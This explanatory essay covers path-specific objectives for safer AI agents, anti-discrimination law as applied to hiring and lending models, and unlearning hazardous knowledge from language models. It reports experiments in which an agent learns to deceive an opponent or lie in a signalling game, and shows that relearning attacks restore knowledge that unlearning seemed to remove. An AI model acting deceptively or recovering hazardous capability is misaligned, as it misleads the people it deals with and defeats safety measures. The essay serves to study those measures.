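Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, use mathematics to distinguish two kinds of moral theory. A *consequentialist* judges actions by their outcomes and chooses the policy with the best expected results from all those available. A *deontologist* first removes the policies that break a moral rule and chooses from the rest. We should therefore expect the rule to exclude some good outcomes, just as a ban on torture might leave the police with fewer confessions. Card and Smith also note a standard objection to deontological theories, which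 is that the particular constraints they impose are hard to justify.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues find both positions defensible, provided people acknowledge the consequences. In their model of diabetes screening, leaving out race and ethnicity would mean not screening nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit. Some people might accept this because they think basing medical decisions on race is inherently wrong.

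The reply works better for some rules than for others. Many people would refuse to penalise an applicant directly for her race even if doing so produced more graduates. Far fewer would accept a lottery to remove one source of bias from a test, especially if separate cutoffs would admit more of the people the rule was meant to protect.

### Agents and delicate states

Path-specific effects can also limit what an AI agent has reason to do. An *agent* here is a program that chooses actions to maximise a reward. For example, a news recommender that earns a reward for every click could learn to recommend articles its users like, but it could also get more clicks by making their tastes more predictable.

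Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call users' preferences a *delicate state*, meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for them and that deliberate attempts to influence them can easily do harm. Nobody wants to specify which political opinions a recommender should encourage, and penalising every change would also be wrong because people change their minds for good reasons. Farquhar and colleagues instead remove the agent's incentive to control the state but still let the agent observe it.

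*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to distinguish an incentive to observe a variable from an incentive to control it. The diagrams show the agent's decisions and rewards as special nodes among the ordinary variables. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path runs from its decision through that variable to its reward. In one example, a program recommends how many calories a person should eat. The program benefits from observing the person's step count, a clue to physical activity, but has no incentive to control that count because its recommendation does not affect it.

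Farquhar and colleagues cut this route during training. Let a be the action the agent is considering, ā a default action, and Z the delicate state. The agent maximises

E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where U is the total reward and Z(ā) is the state as it would have been after the default action. The agent gets credit for what a achieves by other routes, but none for changing Z. This has the same form as the direct effect in the previous section, which kept a mediator at its old value.

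The designer has to estimate Z(ā). The best method is to simulate what would happen under a policy the designer trusts. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the state normally changes, or assume that it stays at its current value.

In a small experiment, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues trained another agent as if the person always stayed on the path, and it took the long way. When they made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way, which shows that it could still respond to a change in the delicate state, here the person's position.

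A second experiment simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked became more likely to return. The researchers trained a group of neural networks and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. To remove the incentive to change preferences, they based these replacements on scores calculated with users' preferences frozen, simulated under random recommendations, or changed by a simple rule. All three methods slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and increased training time by less than 15%.

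None of them stopped the drift in users' tastes. Even random recommendations changed those tastes, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to cause harm as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove, though an example can disprove it.

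Path-specific rules have other limits that resemble those of causal fairness. The designer needs the right causal diagram and must at least partly observe the delicate state, which is hard when that state is someone's beliefs. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific effect, because an early change in the rest of the world can influence later rewards both directly and through the delicate state. A simulator can calculate the effect, and further assumptions may allow an approximation. Someone must also decide which states are delicate. Nabi and Benkeser similarly say that the choice of forbidden paths depends on ethical standards and the setting.

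Cutting a route can also block good influence. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested the method on two simple games. In one, an agent that is usually strong but sometimes weak can defend or retreat, and an opponent decides whether to attack. An ordinary agent always defends, which deceives the opponent when the agent is weak. After the researchers removed the route from the agent's move to the opponent's decision, the agent learned to defend only when it was strong.

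In the other game, the agent could earn a reward only by signalling a hidden number to its partner, and it sometimes had an incentive to lie. Cutting the route prevented honest signals as well as lies, and the agent learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues got better results with a check that rejected deceptive strategies, which found the best honest strategy in both games. However, the check needed a safe strategy to start from and tested every possible situation, which may be impractical in larger problems.

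### Applying the method to hazardous knowledge

Before applying a path-specific rule to the virology assistant, its developer would have to define the variables. They would need to identify the model's knowledge of how viruses evade antibodies, which isn't stored separately in the weights, and define what changing that knowledge would mean. "The same model without this knowledge" is almost as ambiguous as "the same person of another race", because removing the knowledge might also remove some general skill in biology.

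The diagram would then need permitted and forbidden routes. The developer might let the knowledge affect explanations for vaccine designers and decisions to refuse a request, but not instructions for making a virus more dangerous. When one answer could serve either purpose, as with the question about surface proteins, the routes separate only after the answer leaves the model, when someone decides how to use it. The diagram therefore has to include the user's purpose, which the developer can rarely observe. Without knowing that purpose, the developer can't block the harmful influence without also blocking the useful one, as in the signalling game.

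Finally, the developer would need an effect to measure. One candidate is how much further people get with a dangerous task using the assistant's answers than using answers from a version in which the knowledge cannot travel along the forbidden route. Testing what the model knows would not measure this, because the rule allows the knowledge to remain. Some people in the trial would also have to be trying to get around the rule. Farquhar and colleagues consider their method most applicable where accidents are unlikely to do harm but deliberate action easily could, because it removes the agent's own reason to act that way. It does not address malicious users of the assistant, who have their own reasons to cause harm.

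## When does the law allow a necessary criterion that burdens a protected group?

Courts also have to decide which routes from an attribute to a decision are acceptable, and American courts have faced a version of this question in employment since 1971. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can violate it in two ways. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of one of these traits. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice, such as a test that everyone must take, that burdens one group more than others without enough justification. That justification, called *business necessity*, can excuse a neutral practice but not a rule that uses the trait itself.

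### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Before Title VII took effect, one of Duke Power's North Carolina power stations employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day the law took effect, the company began requiring new applicants to the other departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The requirements were the same for everyone, and the lower courts found no intention to discriminate.

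In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees. Chief Justice Burger wrote, "The touchstone is business necessity" (reproduced in Constitutional Law Reporter, 2017). If a practice excludes Black applicants and the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance, the practice is unlawful whatever the motive. Duke Power could not show that its diploma rule related to job performance, and white employees hired before the rule had been doing the same jobs satisfactorily without a diploma.

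*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) concerned what counts as proof. A paper mill that had once reserved its skilled jobs for white workers required a diploma and two general aptitude tests. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the mill adopted the tests without studying whether they predicted performance. Shortly before the trial, it hired a psychologist, who compared employees' scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Court rejected his study, partly because nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had applied. The same objection could apply to a hiring model trained on supervisors' ratings, because the model may reproduce the ratings accurately without predicting good work.

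Under the Supreme Court's *Albemarle* opinion, even if an employer proves that a test is job-related, employees can still win by showing that a different selection method would serve the employer's legitimate interest without a similar racial effect. *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022) describes how courts in this period demanded strict proof of necessity, even for long-established seniority systems.

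The Court became more favourable to employers in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Most of the cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon company were not white, while most workers in its other jobs were. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts the two main holdings. First, workers had to identify the particular practice that caused a disparity, not just show that the disparity existed. Second, the employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification. The workers then had to disprove that justification, so they would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

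Congress moved that burden back to employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but kept the requirement to identify a particular practice. A case now has three steps:

1. **Unequal impact.** The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. **Business necessity.** The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
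3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The Act does not define business necessity. Its statement of purpose refers to the concept as the Supreme Court developed it in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*.

### A hiring model with a strength test

Suppose a warehouse company uses a model to choose staff based on their experience, attendance records and lifting test results. The model does not receive the applicants' sex. Of 200 men and 200 women who apply, 180 men and 80 women can lift 30 kg to shoulder height, and the model rejects everyone who can't.

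Women pass at 40% and men at 90%, so the women's rate is 44% of the men's. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 80% as evidence of unequal impact, a rule of thumb from their 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. A rejected woman can easily trace this gap to the lifting test, because failing it means automatic rejection. If the model blended the test result with hundreds of other inputs, she might have to rerun the model without that result, which would require access to the model and its data. The 1991 Act lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A large neural network might qualify, though an employer could reply that its inputs can be removed one at a time.

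The company must then show that the job requires this much strength. A federal appeals court considered a similar question in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006). A sausage factory in Iowa had introduced a test in which applicants carried a 35-pound bar between two frames for seven minutes. About 97% of men passed but only 38% of women, and women's share of new hires fell from 46% to 15%. The company pointed to a fall in injuries, but it lost because injuries had begun falling before the test was introduced and the test was harder than the job.

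A demanding test can survive a legal challenge if good evidence links its cutoff to job performance. Philadelphia's transit police required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which about 60% of men and 12% of women could do. In *Lanning v. SEPTA*, an appeals court ruled in 1999 that the cutoff had to reflect the minimum ability needed to do the job successfully. In 2002 it accepted the cutoff, based on evidence that between 70% and 90% of those who passed the run could meet the standards for important police tasks, compared with 5% to 20% of those who failed.

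A crude proxy for strength is harder to defend. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which would have excluded about 41% of American women and fewer than 1% of men. The state said the job required strength but offered no evidence linking strength to these measurements. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court said the state could test strength directly.

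Even if the warehouse's boxes do weigh 30 kg, the rejected woman might show that an inexpensive lifting aid would let anyone who can lift 20 kg do the work. If 190 men and 160 women can lift that much, the ratio rises to 84%. Plečko and Bareinboim's formal business necessity set has no equivalent step. It preserves the full effect of a permitted route even if another practice would work as well with a smaller effect.

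Machine learning could make alternatives easier to find. Changing a model's inputs or settings can produce another model that is about as accurate but selects different people, so an employer could train many versions and choose one with a smaller disparity. A rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the computing power to do this, although she must legally prove that the alternative exists.

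### Using the trait itself

The warehouse might instead drop the lifting test and give the model each applicant's sex, because men can lift more on average. If it hired only men, it would reject the 80 women who can lift 30 kg and consider the 20 men who can't. This is disparate treatment, and the 1991 Act explicitly rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

The outcome of *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991) depended on whether a rule was neutral. The company made batteries, which exposed its workers to lead. After several employees became pregnant with high levels of lead in their blood, it barred women from these jobs unless they could prove they were infertile. An appeals court treated the rule as neutral because it aimed to protect unborn children, and accepted it as a business necessity. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the rule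 was not neutral, despite the company's good intentions, because it classified workers by sex and ability to become pregnant even though lead could also harm men's ability to have healthy children.

The company therefore had to rely on a narrower exception for a *bona fide occupational qualification*, which allows an employer to select by religion, sex or national origin when the trait is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that the exception never applies to race. The Court held that the qualification had to concern a worker's ability to do the job. Women who could become pregnant made batteries as well as anyone else, so the exception did not apply.

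The exception did apply in the other part of the Alabama prison case. The Court let the state exclude women from guard jobs involving close contact with inmates in its maximum-security prisons for men. It reasoned that in those violent, understaffed prisons, inmates might attack a guard because she was a woman, which would endanger everyone. Justice Marshall objected that this penalised women for the inmates' behaviour.

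An accurate prediction about a group is not enough to justify a criterion that burdens it either. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required women to pay 14.84% more into its pension fund than men on the same salary for the same monthly pension. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that the difference in life expectancy was real but ruled the higher payments unlawful, because Title VII protects individuals and many women do not live as long as the average man. The Court added that part of the difference might be due to men's heavier smoking.

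*Manhart* is the closest of these cases to the heart-disease calculator. An actuary who ignored sex would underestimate the average cost of women's pensions and overestimate men's, just as a doctor who ignores group membership may misjudge a patient's risk. But pension contributions divide costs, so charging everyone the same makes men subsidise women, whereas an inaccurate prediction may lead to the wrong treatment for a patient without benefiting anyone else. Title VII does not govern a hospital's choice of treatment, and *Manhart* does not require a doctor to ignore a patient's sex.

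### Correcting results by group

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service ranked some job applicants by comparing their test scores only with those of others from the same racial group. The 1991 Act banned this by forbidding employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Separate cutoffs were the most effective method in the studies by Lipton and colleagues and by Lamba and colleagues, but an American employer that applied them to a hiring test would probably break the law. The same is true of causal corrections that add points to an applicant's score because of her group. Using the attribute only during training is less clearly unlawful, because the finished model treats applicants with identical records identically. The statute refers to "employment related tests",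 and it is unclear from the text alone whether every score from a hiring model counts as one.

Courts have treated physical fitness tests more leniently. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that different standards can be lawful if they reflect physiological differences and are equally hard for men and women to meet. This reasoning suits a test of general fitness better than the warehouse's lifting test, because a 30 kg box weighs the same for everyone.

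An employer can also commit disparate treatment by discarding a test because of its racial results. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, held written and oral exams to choose new fire lieutenants and captains. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates (58%) passed, as did 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. The city refused to use the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, so a group of white and Hispanic firefighters sued the city for disparate treatment.

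The firefighters won by five votes to four in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Supreme Court held that an employer can take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven could show unequal pass rates, since Black candidates passed at 54% of the rate of white candidates. But it had no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that an equally valid alternative existed. One suggestion was to give the oral exam more weight, but the Court said changing the weights after the fact might itself violate the ban on altering results by race.

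The Court did allow an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. For a hiring model, this suggests that comparing designs before anyone applies is safer than changing the model after seeing whom it selects. This distinction may be hard to apply when an employer retrains its model every month on the latest applicants.

### Sex in a criminal risk score

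The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the direct use of sex in risk scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had referred to Eric Loomis's high COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that considering sex violated his right to due process. The court replied that men and women reoffend at different rates, so taking sex into account makes the scores more accurate. It also found no proof that the sentencing judge had relied on his sex.

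The court in *Loomis* therefore accepted the kind of argument that the court in *Manhart* had rejected, though under different law. Title VII does not cover sentencing, and Loomis did not argue that the score denied him the equal protection of the laws, which might have been a stronger argument. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had shown that police arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving and only 0.18% of young women. The Court found this too weak a reason for treating every young man differently.

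The Wisconsin court limited how judges could use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or be the deciding factor in whether to supervise an offender in the community. Reports containing scores must also include warnings that the method is a trade secret, that the scores are based on data about groups, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores classify too many minority offenders as high-risk. This is a weak form of controlled use because it relies on judges to give a score they have already seen only the permitted weight.

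### European law

European law makes a similar distinction. An employer can defend *indirect discrimination*, the counterpart of disparate impact, by showing that a neutral practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination is usually lawful only under specific exceptions.

One such exception let EU countries allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in *Test-Achats* (2011), with effect from 21 December 2012. The court objected that an exception with no time limit was contrary to the law's aim of equal treatment in insurance.

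The European Commission then published guidelines on what insurers could still do. They could collect data on customers' sex and use it to estimate their total liabilities, as long as individual customers did not pay different premiums because of it. They could charge more for cars with powerful engines, even if men drive more of them, because engine size predicts accidents independently of sex. They could not base car insurance premiums on a driver's height or weight, which would have served mainly as proxies for sex.

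The EU's AI Act (2024) deals with a practical problem: developers often cannot detect discrimination unless they know which group people belong to. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act makes an exception for developers of *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. They can process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under these conditions:

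- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect people's privacy.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- The developer does not share the data with anyone else.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
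- The developer records why it needed the data and why nothing else would do.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, extends this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, to other AI systems and models. It keeps the standard of strict necessity.

These conditions make controlled use a legal duty, because they tie the data to a single purpose and restrict who can see it. They work best for audits and corrections made during training. A method that requires each person's ethnicity for every decision, such as separate cutoffs, is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the data once the bias is gone. The special restrictions do not cover sex or age, which developers can process under ordinary data protection rules.

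### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in the law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14281*. The order told agencies to give enforcement of such liability low priority and to review pending investigations, lawsuits and court settlements that relied on it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). It also told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

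An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but the government can change how it interprets one. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel argued that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had been applying disparate impact unconstitutionally. The Office reasoned that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear liability will choose staff by race to balance their workforce, and it cited New Haven's treatment of its firefighters as an example. It would therefore use disparate impact only to detect probable intentional discrimination.

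On this view, a practice counts as a business necessity if it is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related. An applicant who proposes an alternative must prove that it would work equally well, and loses if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. The sausage factory would probably have won under this standard, since a lifting test is plausibly connected to a job that involves lifting.

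The Supreme Court has supported the concern about racial balancing, warning in a 2015 housing case that disparate-impact liability without safeguards could lead to quotas. The opinion's definition of necessity is harder to reconcile with the history of Title VII. In *Griggs*, the Court found a violation despite a finding of no discriminatory intent. Even *Wards Cove* required a practice to serve an employer's legitimate goals in a significant way, and Congress then passed a law meant to restore the earlier concept of necessity. A test that only irrational practices fail would demand less of employers than *Wards Cove* did.

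The opinion does not bind the courts; it "binds only the EEOC, which asked for the opinion", according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion leaves private lawsuits and state law in place. But it has changed what federal agencies do. The government's personnel office, OPM, removed the 1978 guidelines on selection tests from its own hiring regulations but still requires its practices to be job-related. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC also planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction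 and arrest record guidance*).

The administration also wants to stop requiring tens of thousands of private employers to report their workforce demographics each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Ending these reports would remove one source of evidence of unequal impact without changing any employer's decisions.

### Credit and housing

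The rules for lenders have changed more. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending, and since 1977 its main regulation had referred to an *effects test* modelled on *Griggs*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed this test, effective 21 July 2026. The new text, which the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reproduces in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. A lender still breaks the rule if it designs or applies a neutral criterion as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group.

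Suppose a lender's model learns to reject people who have moved house recently, and this excludes more Black applicants than white applicants with the same ability to repay. The old regulation might have required the lender to show that the criterion met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. The new regulation requires an applicant to show that the lender intended the result, so it does not cover unintended proxies.

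The Bureau bases its argument on the wording of the statutes. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, explains that the statutes on housing and age discrimination contain phrases about the effects of a practice, such as "otherwise adversely affect", while the credit statute refers only to discrimination "on the basis of" a trait. One federal appeals court had noted this difference without deciding what it implied. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, replies that congressional reports from the 1970s show that Congress intended to apply *Griggs* to credit, and that Congress amended the Act several times without rejecting the effects test. The textual argument is serious, but so is the argument from nearly 50 years of contrary practice. Judges will decide between them, and Husch Blackwell reports that no appeals court has definitively ruled out disparate-impact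 claims under the Act.

The rule also restricts direct use of a trait to help people. Commercial lenders could previously use race or sex to decide who was eligible for special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. They can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. But Husch Blackwell says the Bureau has signalled that lenders may still estimate applicants' groups and monitor outcomes for disparities for their own purposes.

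Two groups of opponents have sued over the rule. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the more recent case on 29 October 2026. It challenges all three main changes, including limits on claims that lenders discouraged people from applying (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Mortgage lenders can still be sued for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015 in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. The federal housing department proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation in January 2026, but the National Consumer Law Center points out that this would not remove the right to sue under the Act. State laws can also cover car loans, credit cards and other borrowing. Maryland wrote protection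 against discriminatory effects into its housing law in May 2026, and New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike down the New Jersey rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

### The Workday case

Private plaintiffs are also testing how these laws apply to AI. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, and a proposed class action filed in 2023 alleges that it discriminates against Black people, women and people over 40. On 22 June 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to dismiss most of the recent additions to the case. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening* (2026) reports that she rejected a claim about Asian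 American applicants on procedural grounds.

Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can apply even when Workday screens people in other states for jobs outside California, because the alleged conduct took place at its California headquarters. If higher courts agree, a state with strict laws could regulate hiring software used across the country, regardless of what federal agencies choose to enforce.

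Workday says that the claims are false and that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits. This defence relies on fairness through unawareness. It could work against a claim that the software deliberately uses race, but not against a claim that neutral criteria have an unequal effect.

Lin also allowed a claim that the software rejects people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. She did not decide whether Workday's software uses such gaps. The Americans with Disabilities Act has its own version of business necessity for selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people. If the plaintiffs prove that the software uses gaps and that this screens out people who have been ill, the defence will have to show that a gap in someone's work history is related to how well they would do the job.

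## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a model after training?

Removing dangerous knowledge from the virology assistant requires changing the model's weights, whereas an employer that loses a disparate-impact case can remove the offending criterion from its hiring model's inputs. Unlearning changes the weights and can make a model fail tests of hazardous knowledge, but brief further training often restores most of what seemed lost.

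*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces early unlearning research to the EU's right to be forgotten, a privacy right that lets people ask a company to delete their data. The surest way to comply is to retrain the model without that data. One early scheme reduced the work by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so a deletion request meant retraining only one of them.

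That works if the developer knows which records to remove, but knowledge of a subject is scattered across papers, books and casual messages that nobody has listed. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) therefore proposes using "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a capability that the examples only illustrate. Removing hazardous knowledge usually requires unlearning.

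### A forget set and a retain set

The developer first collects two bodies of text. The *forget set* illustrates the knowledge to remove, and the *retain set* illustrates what the model should keep. The developer then fine-tunes the model to minimise

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss.

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss is low when the model performs about as well as before on the retain set, and α sets how much weight the retain loss gets. In a simple version called *gradient difference*, the developer reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making each correct next word less probable, while continuing ordinary training on the retain set. The model may lose general abilities along with the hazardous knowledge if α is too small, and the hazardous knowledge stays if α is too large.

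### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both a widely used test of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method for removing it. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. Publishing questions about truly dangerous knowledge would spread that knowledge, so the test covers knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. The team held back 122 biology questions it considered too sensitive to publish. A model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute.

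A model's score doesn't prove whether it is dangerous. A model with a high score may be unable to combine the facts into a workable plan, and a model with a low score can still give hazardous detail in its wrong answers.

The method, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), acts on the numbers inside the model. As a language model reads text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of one) as a list of numbers, which later layers use. RMU picks one layer and a random direction u, and defines

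forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set.

Here h(t) is the layer's list of numbers for token t, h₀(t) is the original model's list, and c sets how far to push along u. The double bars with the exponent mean squared distance.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. The original model represents one virus as (1, −2) and another as (3, 1), and the target c·u is (6, 8). The squared distances to the target are 125 and 58. RMU reduces both by changing the weights of just three layers, which moves both representations towards (6, 8). Later layers can then no longer distinguish the two viruses, and they receive larger numbers than they normally handle. Tokens in harmless text keep roughly their old numbers.

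Li and colleagues tried RMU on three open-weight models. The table shows accuracy before and after, and guessing would score 25%. The general knowledge scores are from MMLU.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

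General knowledge dropped only slightly, but the losses were larger in subjects close to the target. Zephyr-7B retained its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which honest students need. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology texts to protect such subjects, but RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles as the retain set, because material close to the forget set could reteach the model the knowledge being removed. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

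### Gone or hidden

Li and colleagues also checked whether RMU had only hidden the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained to read the answers from the model's internal activity did little better than guessing. An automated search for a prompt to extract an answer succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. However, the search used only one question from each field, and Li and colleagues conceded that changing three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

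Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine training one model in a world where the answer is 1948 and another where it is 1949, then unlearning the date in both. The date is gone if the final weights give no clue to which world the model came from. Formally,

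I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the true answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process, and I is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the weights still depend on the answer, the unlearning has at most hidden it.

Nobody can train a model in two worlds for every fact, so Deeb and Roger use a more practical test. They choose facts where knowing some barely helps in guessing the others, and unlearn them all. They then retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining material doesn't contain the remaining answers, so if the model gets far more of them right than it would by guessing, the information must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

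They applied this to gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, including a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. If the original scored 65%, for example, the unlearned models would score at least 57%, whereas a model with none of the knowledge would score about 25% by guessing. Retraining brought back the dates of historical events even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other knowledge to 25%.

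Unlearning worked better on invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods seemed to remove most of them, with recovery below 35%. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, and warn that tests on facts added this way may make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

Passing the test would not prove that the knowledge is gone, because a removal method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining the model on some facts would then not expose the others. The test also can't cover a skill such as programming, which is hard to divide into independent facts.

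### Why the knowledge comes back

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. A model's internal representations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions. Many texts share these directions, so retraining on related material quickly changes them back. Under simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues derive

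share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−kσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and k is a constant. If kσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3%.

Their method therefore ignores the dominant directions when it computes the forget loss. They tested it on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Deeb and Roger's procedure, using a model that originally scored 57.6%. RMU lowered this score to 28.7%, but retraining raised it to 54.6%. The best combination of methods lowered it to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. This combination barely changed the model's general knowledge score, from 65.1% to 64.7%, whereas RMU reduced it to 52.8%.

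Most of the resistance to retraining comes from an earlier technique, which removes dominant directions from each weight update. With the basic method alone, accuracy after retraining was 55.8%. Adding only Xiao and colleagues' addition lowered it to 52.0%, using only the earlier technique lowered it to 37.2%, and using both lowered it to 31.6%.

Other recent results are also mixed. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a standard method initially held Zephyr-7B to 26% on hazardous biology questions. After further training with 60 examples, the score rose to 63%, about what Li and colleagues had measured before any unlearning. An improved method held it to 36%. But making a model resist relearning can also reduce its general knowledge. *SAUL* (2026) compares methods that all reduce WMDP scores to near chance. A method designed to resist relearning left the general knowledge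 score at 41.4%, compared with 53.5% for another method.

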